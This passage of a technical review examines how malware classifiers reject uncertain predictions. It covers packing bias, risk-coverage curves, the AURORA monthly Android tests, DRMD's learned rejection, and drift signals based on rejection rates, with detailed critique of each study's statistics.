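*When Malware is Packin’ Heat* notes that developers of legitimate software also pack their programs, to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. But packed malware is far more common than packed benign software in most collections, so a classifier can learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malice. Mohammed and Zhang (2026) tested for this in *Beyond the Wrapper* by training a neural network on six mixtures of 8,792 files. Half of each mixture was packed malware and half was benign software, of which the packed share ranged from none to all. They used TRUSTEE, which approximates a model with a small decision tree, to find the features that mattered most, then examined these by hand. Traces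 of packing, file metadata and fragments of text made up 85% to 90% of them. However, none of the mixtures contained unpacked malware, so in the mixture with no packed benign files, packing alone was enough to tell the classes apart.

Packing does not defeat such detectors in general. A detector trained on 60% of the UCSB files misclassified only 2.0% of the other files it was tested on from the same collection. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) concludes from the work of Aghakhani and colleagues that a model can classify packed files if the packers are not too novel and the training data represent them properly. According to *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), common packers leave some parts of a file unchanged, which a classifier can still use.

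Yumlembam and colleagues describe the move from EMBER to UCSB as a covariate shift, in which the features change but their relation to the label does not. If the detector had learned from EMBER that packed files are usually malicious, the relation between packing and the label changed too. A rejection rule then has to find errors that the model makes by applying a pattern it learned in training.

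### Where the fall from 22.8% to 16% comes from

The headline result compares two incorrect acceptance rates, each the share of all wrong predictions that the rule accepts ($100 - R$). The correct acceptance rate, $A$, is the share of correct predictions that the rule accepts. The table below adds the error rate among accepted labels, calculated from the counts.

| Rule | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Errors among accepted | Files rejected |
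|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 100% | 100% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Probability threshold | 73.9% | 52.0% | 21.7% | 32.3% |
| Threshold on expected entropy | 42.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 62.4% |
| Evaluator, probability score | 50.0% | 22.8% | 15.2% | 57.7% |
| Evaluator, expected entropy | 34.3% | 16.1% | 15.6% | 70.8% |
| Evaluator, entropy of expected prediction | 35.7% | 17.5% | 16.1% | 69.4% |
| Evaluator, knowledge uncertainty | 34.9% | 17.1% | 16.1% | 70.1% |

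Replacing the probability score with expected entropy lowered the incorrect acceptance rate from 22.8% to 16.1%, a relative reduction of 29%, and the correct acceptance rate from 50.0% to 34.3%, a relative reduction of 31%. The error rate among accepted labels rose slightly, although the abstract calls the correct acceptance rate competitive.

In this test, expected entropy did no better than the probability score plus random rejections. The evaluator with the probability score accepted 131,848 labels, of which 20,037 were wrong. Discarding 31% of those labels at random would leave 90,983, of which about 13,800 would be wrong. The evaluator with expected entropy also accepted 90,983 labels, of which 14,157 were wrong.

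The old probability score also does better on $H$, the criterion that the paper proposes. The evaluator scores 60.7 with it and 48.7 with expected entropy.

The counts for each class show which errors got through.

| Accepted labels | Evaluator, probability score | Evaluator, expected entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, labelled benign | 8,847 | 4,924 |
| Benign, labelled malware (false positive) | 19,998 | 14,015 |
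| Malicious, labelled malware | 102,964 | 71,902 |
| Malicious, labelled benign (false negative) | 39 | 142 |

The only improvement was a drop of 5,983 in false positives. Precision among accepted labels was 83.7% with both scores. Accepted false negatives rose from 39 to 142 even though the evaluator accepted far fewer benign labels. The share of accepted benign labels that were wrong therefore rose from 0.4% to 2.8%. With expected entropy, the system still blocked one in seven packed benign programs, cleared one in twenty and sent the rest to analysts.

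A site that especially wants to avoid false alarms could still prefer the stricter rule. With penalties of 1, 10 and 100, the total penalty is about 2.2 million with the probability score and 1.6 million with expected entropy. Rejecting every file would reduce it to only 311,714. The best decision for packed files is then to ignore the detector until someone retrains it on packed programs.

An operator without labels could have noticed the problem from the rising rejection rate. The plain probability threshold rejected 9% of files on EMBER, 20% on BODMAS and 32% on the packed files. The evaluator with knowledge uncertainty rejected 18%, 34% and 70%. If the files stay exchangeable, this evaluator should keep rejecting about 18%, so any lasting rise means that the files have changed.

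### One validation set for five choices

The same held-out 10% of files determined the isotonic function, the temperature, the blending weight, the p-values and the threshold. On EMBER this set has 155,000 files. At the test-set error rate, the detector would misclassify about 750 of them, so chance alone moves $R$ by about one percentage point. This is tolerable, but a company with 5,000 labelled files and an equally good detector would have only about 24 errors, and each would move $R$ by about four points.

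Reusing the validation files is a problem at any sample size, because isotonic regression fits its steps to their labels and so tends to make them look more typical of their classes than new files. The effect is probably small with 155,000 files. A second held-out set, used only for p-values and the threshold, would remove it.

The random splits probably matter more. Yumlembam and colleagues split EMBER and UCSB at random because some of the collections lack precise dates. But EMBER records the month of each file, which Barbero and colleagues used in their Windows test. A random split mixes older and newer files, so the EMBER results don't measure how the detector performs on files newer than its training data. Yumlembam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to split by time in future work.

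They also acknowledge that a threshold may fail if the validation data do not reflect later changes, and that their scores may become unreliable when future malware families differ entirely from known ones. They did not test malware deliberately altered to deceive the detector.

The paper lacks two comparisons. The first is between $H$ and the F1 criterion with its 15% limit. The paper recommends $H$ as the better of the two, but it also used $H$ to choose the threshold for the evaluator with the probability score, which it presents as the state of the art and credits to Barbero and colleagues. The second is between evaluators that accept the same number of files. The evaluators accepted different numbers on the packed collection, so the results don't show that entropy scores find errors better than probabilities. Testing this would require tightening the probability-based evaluator until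 it also accepted 90,983 files, then counting the errors among the files each evaluator accepted.

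## 2025 to 2026: monthly tests of whether uncertain predictions are the wrong ones

Later work compares uncertainty scores at every acceptance rate, which avoids the unequal acceptance rates of the packed-file test. It also repeats the comparison month by month on newer files.

### Risk-coverage curves

A threshold sets how many predictions a rule accepts, and the score's ranking alone determines which ones. To evaluate that ranking, researchers sort the predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and compute the error rate among the accepted predictions after each step. The risk-coverage curve plots these error rates against the acceptance rate.

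Suppose a detector labels ten files and gets two wrong, and the errors rank fourth and ninth when the predictions are sorted from most to least confident. A perfect confidence score would rank them ninth and tenth.

| Predictions accepted | Error rate with this score | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 0% |
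| 8 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 9 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Average over all ten steps | 13.1% | 3.1% |

The average is the area under the curve (AURC). Even a perfect ranking has some area, because accepting every prediction includes accepting the errors. The excess area, E-AURC, is the AURC minus that minimum. Here it is 0.131 − 0.031 = 0.100, or 10.0 when multiplied by 100, as is common in tables. A random ranking would have an E-AURC of 16.9 on average on the same scale.

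Errors near the top of the ranking raise E-AURC the most. If the first error had been ranked first instead of fourth, E-AURC would be 28.3, much worse than random. A detector with three errors out of ten, all ranked last, would score 0 despite its lower accuracy, so E-AURC has to be read together with a measure of detection. E-AURC also counts false positives and false negatives alike.

### Why recalibration cannot repair a bad ranking

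*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analyses the gap between the accuracy of the accepted predictions and the accuracy that a perfect ranking of the predictions would give. Summed over all acceptance rates, this gap equals E-AURC. The paper traces the gap to five sources: labels that nobody could predict from the features, a model too simple for the task, a poor ranking, chance in small samples, and a remainder that includes drift.

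The result on calibration follows from the definition. Suppose a detector's confidence is too high, and a developer lowers 0.99 to 0.90, 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.90 to 0.70. The files stay in the same order of confidence, so a rule that accepts the most confident half accepts the same files and makes the same errors. The probabilities now match the detector's accuracy more closely, but the rule is no better at finding mistakes.

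The result has some exceptions. Temperature scaling can change the order of files by confidence when there are many classes, but not when there are two, because confidence then depends only on the size of the difference between the two outputs, and dividing every difference by the same constant keeps their sizes in the same order. Isotonic regression can give several files the same score, so a threshold must accept or reject them together. Rabanser and Papernot warn against histogram binning for the same reason.

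Recalibrating the malware probability can also change how files with different labels rank by confidence. Suppose one file has a malware probability of 0.95 and another has 0.10, so the detector labels the second benign with a confidence of 0.90. If calibration changes these probabilities to 0.80 and 0.02, the benign label becomes the more confident one, although the malware probabilities keep their order. A developer could get the same effect by setting a separate threshold for each class.

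In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on photographs from 100 classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because an average can change how predictions rank by confidence. The gap grew when the images were corrupted more severely and when the model was tested on tissue scans from a different hospital. Rabanser and Papernot did not test malware or follow a model over time.

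### AURORA: thirty months of Android apps

Herzog and colleagues measured ranking and rejection month by month with a test framework called AURORA. The first version of their paper compared four classifiers and left out Transcendent. A reviewer objected to the omission and found that the released code set the threshold only once, although the paper described resetting it every month. The newest version resets it monthly in all experiments and covers ten classifiers and four Transcendent configurations.

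The main data come from Hypercube, a collection of Android apps. The version used appears to count an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products detect it. The classifiers are first trained on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. Data from the first half of 2022 are used to choose settings, and the evaluation runs from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month the classifier labels the new apps, and is then updated with the true labels of the 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps whose predictions are most uncertain. Every configuration ran with five random seeds.

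The ten classifiers range from Drebin's linear model and a random forest to DeepDrebin, a small neural network on Drebin's features, and DRMD, which learns from rewards. Two others, CADE and HCC, learn a representation in which similar apps lie close together. Herzog and colleagues gave each of these two a second score, so that the same predictions could be ranked in two ways:

- CADE's own score measures how unusual an app's distance from the centre of the nearest known group is.
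- HCC's own score, the pseudo-loss, is high when the nearest known apps with the predicted label are far away or those with the other label are close.
- The alternative for both is the ordinary classifier probability.

The Transcendent configurations combine the inductive or cross-conformal evaluator with Drebin or DeepDrebin. Unlike the original method, they use a rejection quota instead of searching for thresholds on labelled data, and the cross-conformal version takes the median of the p-values from its five folds instead of counting votes. The results therefore test Transcendent's scores more than its complete procedure.

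### Resetting the threshold without labels

The AURORA threshold needs only the uncertainty scores of past apps:

1. At the start of a month, pool the scores from the previous six months.
2. Multiply the monthly quota by six. For 400 rejections a month, this gives 2,400.
3. Set the threshold at the 2,400th-highest score in the pool.
4. During the month, reject every app whose score is above the threshold.
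5. At the end of the month, add the new scores to the pool and drop the oldest month.

If 4,000 apps arrived in each of the six months, the pool holds 24,000 scores and the threshold rejects about 10% of them. If only 2,000 apps arrive the next month and their scores are distributed as before, the threshold rejects about 200, half the quota of 400. This matters in the Hypercube test, where monthly arrivals fell from about 5,600 to 1,700.

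Transcendent's search sets the original thresholds once, on labelled calibration files. The developer therefore knows how many errors got through on that old data, but the workload can grow, as it did on the apps from 2014 to 2018. The monthly method aims for a steady workload, without using information about errors.

Resetting the threshold each month also weakens the warning that a rising rejection rate gives under a fixed threshold. If predictions for new apps gradually become more uncertain, the threshold rises with the scores, so the rule accepts apps that it would have rejected half a year earlier.

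Herzog and colleagues compared resetting the threshold each month with fixing it on the scores from the first half of 2022. Neither method used true labels, and both had a quota of 400 rejections a month. Across the 16 combinations of classifier and score, the fixed threshold rejected an average of 301 apps a month and the reset one 417. Resetting reduced the root-mean-square deviation from the quota, taken as the median across combinations, from 257 apps to 148. However, it also lowered average F1 among accepted predictions from 34.1% to 31.5%, because most combinations rejected more apps and lost correct predictions along with errors.

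Whether the threshold is fixed or reset can change which method looks best. With the fixed threshold, HCC's pseudo-loss had the highest F1 among accepted labels, 53.7%, but it rejected 38% of all apps. Resetting the threshold halved its rejections and cut its F1 to 43.2%. The comparison does not include thresholds chosen using labels, so it is unclear whether labels would have led to a better threshold.

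### The best detector was not the best at ranking its errors

These are selected results for 400 new labels and a quota of 400 rejections a month. The quota averages 11.7% of arriving apps.

| Classifier and score | F1, all labels | E-AURC (×100) | F1, accepted labels | Apps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 43.6% | 10.3% |
| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.15 | 34.2% | 11.2% |
| HCC, probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 25.8% | 10.2% |
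| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 7.12 | 43.2% | 16.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 31.1% | 9.9% |
| CADE, probability | 38.3% | 7.04 | 2.7% | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 42.5% | 12.7% |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 24.7% | 10.9% |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 23.1% | 10.1% |
| Cross-conformal, DeepDrebin | 38.4% | 4.70 | 45.4% | 11.4% |
| Cross-conformal, Drebin | 32.2% | 5.17 | 38.2% | 9.9% |

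DRMD had the highest F1 at every label budget, from 33.1% with 50 labels a month to 43.5% with 400. Either DeepDrebin or the cross-conformal evaluator around it always had the lowest E-AURC.

For a detector with an error rate of 8.1%, the median in this test, a random ranking has an E-AURC of about 7.8. By that measure, CADE's distance score was no better than chance. DeepDrebin's ranking had an E-AURC about two fifths lower than a random ranking's. When DeepDrebin accepted only the more confident half of its labels, 4.6% of the accepted labels were wrong.

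Even the better rankings left most errors unreviewed. In a month with 3,500 apps and an error rate of 8%, about 280 labels are wrong, so a perfect ranking would place all of them among the first 400 apps reviewed. The 400 most uncertain apps contained between 17% and 31% of each month's errors, compared with 11.7% for a random choice. At 31%, an analyst would find about 87 of the 280 errors.

### When rejection lowers F1

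Rejection lowered F1 among accepted labels for nine of the 16 combinations with the 400-label budget and for ten with each smaller budget. DeepDrebin ranked errors best, but its F1 still fell by 7.4 points. The rules rejected correct detections faster than errors, and with so little malware, each lost detection has a large effect on F1.

All four Transcendent configurations gained at every budget, by 0.7 to 3.7 points with 50 to 200 labels a month and by 6.0 to 7.0 points with 400. Credibility probably helps because its lowest possible value differs between the two labels. The configurations use a signed score, so any malicious calibration app on the benign side of the boundary is less typical of malware than any app labelled malware. If the model misses 20% of the malicious calibration apps, every malware label therefore has a credibility of at least 0.20. If it mislabels only 1% of the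 benign ones, the credibility of a benign label can fall to 0.01. A single threshold of 0.10 would then reject only benign labels, including those of some missed malware, and no detections would be lost. In Jordaney's Android test, all the rejected apps had been labelled benign.

The published results cannot confirm this explanation, because Herzog and colleagues give no false positive or false negative rates for the Hypercube test. They considered reporting the share of malware that the rule accepts as benign, but dropped it as redundant with F1 and the other measures. F1 is not a substitute, since many false alarms and few misses can produce the same F1 as the reverse. A reviewer had already pointed out that F1 weights both errors equally, although Herzog and colleagues consider missed malware worse.

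The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of classifier. Switching HCC from the probability to the pseudo-loss worsened E-AURC from 5.36 to 7.12 but changed the effect on F1 from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 4.1. The rule also rejected more apps with the pseudo-loss, so part of the difference comes from a stricter threshold. CADE's probability performed worst, with an F1 of 2.7% on accepted apps. Many of its scores were tied, which made the quota hard to meet. In 31 of 150 monthly results, the rule accepted fewer than 20 apps, too few to compute F1.

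### Ranking and workload over time

With 50 to 200 labels, every combination also lost between 1.0 and 1.6 points of F1 a month, compared with a loss of 0.8 to 1.6 points with 400 labels.

To test whether the uncertainty rankings also got worse over time, Herzog and colleagues computed the probability that a wrong label has a higher uncertainty score than a right one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. With 400 labels, this probability fell for 13 of the 16 combinations. Between the first and last six months, it dropped from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin and from 0.62 to 0.48 for HCC's pseudo-loss. Rankings from the Transcendent configurations worsened faster than those from the classifiers they wrap. For example, the probability for the cross-conformal version of DeepDrebin fell from 0.71 to 0.61. In this test, a conformal evaluator improved the accepted labels but did not make the system more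 stable.

Most combinations stayed below the quota. Thirteen rejected between 8.9% and 11.4% of apps, and for 12 of these the shortfall grew over time. The cross-conformal evaluator around DeepDrebin came closest, averaging 397 rejections a month, although it typically missed the quota by about 116 apps in individual months. Using CADE's probability led to an average of 993 rejections a month, two and a half times the quota. A team with a hard limit on reviews would need a daily cap or a queue as well as a threshold.

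The simulation helps the classifiers by assuming that analysts return correct labels at once. It also applies the rejection rule afterwards, so rejections do not affect which apps the model learns from. A reviewer added that a score good at finding current errors may not find the apps most worth labelling, since many errors may be near-duplicates. The test doesn't compare the scores' choices with a random selection of apps, so it can't separate how well a score finds errors from how well it picks apps to label.

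### Results on three older collections

Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on AndroZoo apps from 2020 and 2021, on the APIGraph collection from 2013 to 2018, and on the Android data of Barbero and colleagues. On AndroZoo, at every budget, HCC had the highest F1 and the cross-conformal evaluator around Drebin had the lowest E-AURC. On the other two datasets, the same method had both the highest F1 and the lowest E-AURC in six of the eight combinations of data and budget. The best method for detection is therefore often, but not always, different from the best method for ranking predictions by uncertainty.

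Rejection worked better here than on Hypercube, raising F1 for DeepDrebin and all Transcendent configurations on every collection and at every budget. With 400 labels a month on APIGraph, DeepDrebin's F1 rose from 92.8% to 96.1%. On AndroZoo, F1 rose from 72.3% to 87.0% for the inductive evaluator around Drebin, but fell from 84.5% to 51.2% for HCC with its pseudo-loss. Quotas were harder to meet on AndroZoo, where 400 rejections amounted to about 37% of monthly arrivals but most rules rejected only 17% to 21%.

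On Barbero and colleagues' data, Drebin averaged an F1 of 83.2% before rejection when retrained with 400 new labels a month. The same kind of classifier scored about 48% on a comparable average without retraining. The tests differ in details such as the months covered, but new labels clearly helped this detector far more than rejection, which added only 2.3 points after retraining.

A rejection rule can fail even when F1 holds steady or improves. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, while the probability that a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

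### DRMD: rejection as a learned action

All the rules so far add a threshold to a classifier that has already been trained. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) instead train a neural network to choose whether to label each app benign, label it malware or reject it. The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying these actions and adjusting itself to earn higher rewards. Each app is a separate decision with its own reward.

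The network receives a positive reward for a correct label and an equal penalty for a wrong one. Since about a tenth of the apps are malicious, both amounts are ten times as large for malware. They also increase with the time between the first training app and the app being classified, so that recent apps count for more. To calculate the reward for rejecting an app, the formula takes the reward for the label the network would otherwise have chosen, reverses its sign, multiplies it by 10 if the label was right or by 0.1 if it was wrong, and subtracts a fixed amount.

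For an app that appeared two months after the first one, with a cost of 0.1, the rewards are:

| True class | Right label | Wrong label | Rejecting a right label | Rejecting a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | +1 | −1 | −10.1 | 0 |
| Malicious | +10 | −10 | −100.1 | +0.9 |

(The paper lists the costs as −0.1 and −1.0. Subtracting a negative number would reward rejection, but the text describes a penalty, and the table follows the text.)

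With these rewards, a network that maximised its reward perfectly would never reject an app, because switching to the other label always earns more than rejecting. Suppose the network would otherwise label an app benign. If benign is wrong, labelling the app malware earns +10 and rejecting it earns +0.9. If benign is right, labelling it malware earns −1 and rejecting it earns −10.1. The same holds when the network would otherwise choose malware. Under Chow's rule, by contrast, a rejection always costs less than an error. DRMD's rejections must come from imperfect training, which makes it hard to control their number through the cost.

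McFadden and colleagues tested on the data of Barbero and colleagues and on Hypercube apps from 2021 to 2023, using either 10,000 Drebin features or RAMDA's 379 features. They trained on the first year of each dataset and measured the area under time for F1 on the later years. On Hypercube with Drebin features, raising the cost from 0 to 0.1 and then to 1 lowered the average number of rejections from 80 a month to 53 and then 45. On Barbero and colleagues' data with RAMDA features, the average hardly changed, going from 585 to 592 and then 583.

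Without retraining, and with the same number of apps rejected, the learned rejection beat the best of three conventional classifiers in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 18.7 points. Most of this margin comes from the settings with RAMDA features, where the conventional classifiers barely worked. With Drebin features, the differences ranged from −2.3 to +8.3 points.

A more direct test is whether learning to reject beats a version of DRMD that learns only to label and then rejects its most uncertain apps each month. The published tables allow this comparison:

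| Data and features | Learned rejection (cost 0.1): rejected per month | Learned rejection: F1 over time | Most uncertain apps: rejected per month | Most uncertain apps: F1 over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 53 | 67.4 | 50 | 62.9 |
| Hypercube, RAMDA | 630 | 53.8 | 400 | 51.5 |
| 2014–2018, Drebin | 242 | 61.1 | 200 | 61.3 |
| 2014–2018, RAMDA | 592 | 55.4 | 400 | 55.0 |

The learned action was clearly better only in the first row. In the other three it rejected more apps for a similar or slightly higher score. But it can accept or reject an app as soon as it arrives, whereas choosing the most uncertain apps of a month means waiting until the month is over. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

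When rejections were the only source of new labels, the network could be left with almost nothing to learn from. With a cost of 1 on the older data and Drebin features, it rejected fewer than three apps a month and scored 53.7, below the 58.0 of the version that only labels apps and never retrains. McFadden and colleagues solved this by adding uncertain apps to the rejected ones until they reached a fixed label budget. With 400 labels a month, the score rose to 71.6.

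Herzog and colleagues tested DRMD with its reject action switched off, so their results cover its labels and confidence but not its learned rejections.

### The rejection rate as a warning of lost accuracy

Transcendent began as a way to detect drift without labels, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) tests whether its rejection rate does that for Windows malware. The researchers took the six largest families in EMBER2024, divided their files into two-month windows and trained a small decision tree in each window to tell two families apart. They then correlated Transcendent's rejection rate with the change in the tree's accuracy in the next window.

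The average rank correlation was 0.23 for the inductive evaluator, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between families, and −0.08 for the cross-conformal evaluator, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The researchers' own signal, which compares the rules of successive trees by how much weight they give each feature, had an average correlation of 0.42. For Wacatac against Expiro, however, the inductive evaluator reached 0.85 and the rule comparison only 0.36. Kalný and colleagues conclude that the signals complement each other and suggest combining them.

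The evidence for either signal is thin. Two-month windows probably leave only about six points per family, and a rank correlation over six points must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The signs of the correlations are also puzzling. As malware changes, the similarity measured by the rule comparison should fall and the rejection rate should rise. If both predicted the same loss of accuracy, their correlations would have opposite signs, but the paper treats positive values as a success for both.

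The setting also differs from a detector's usual task because the trees used only ten features and never had to recognise benign files. The researchers did not report how Transcendent performed at separating malware from benign software. On that harder task, even their own signals had weak average correlations, and the direction varied between families. A rising rejection rate gives an operator a reason to label a sample of recent files, but this study gives no threshold at which the rise reliably means that accuracy has dropped.
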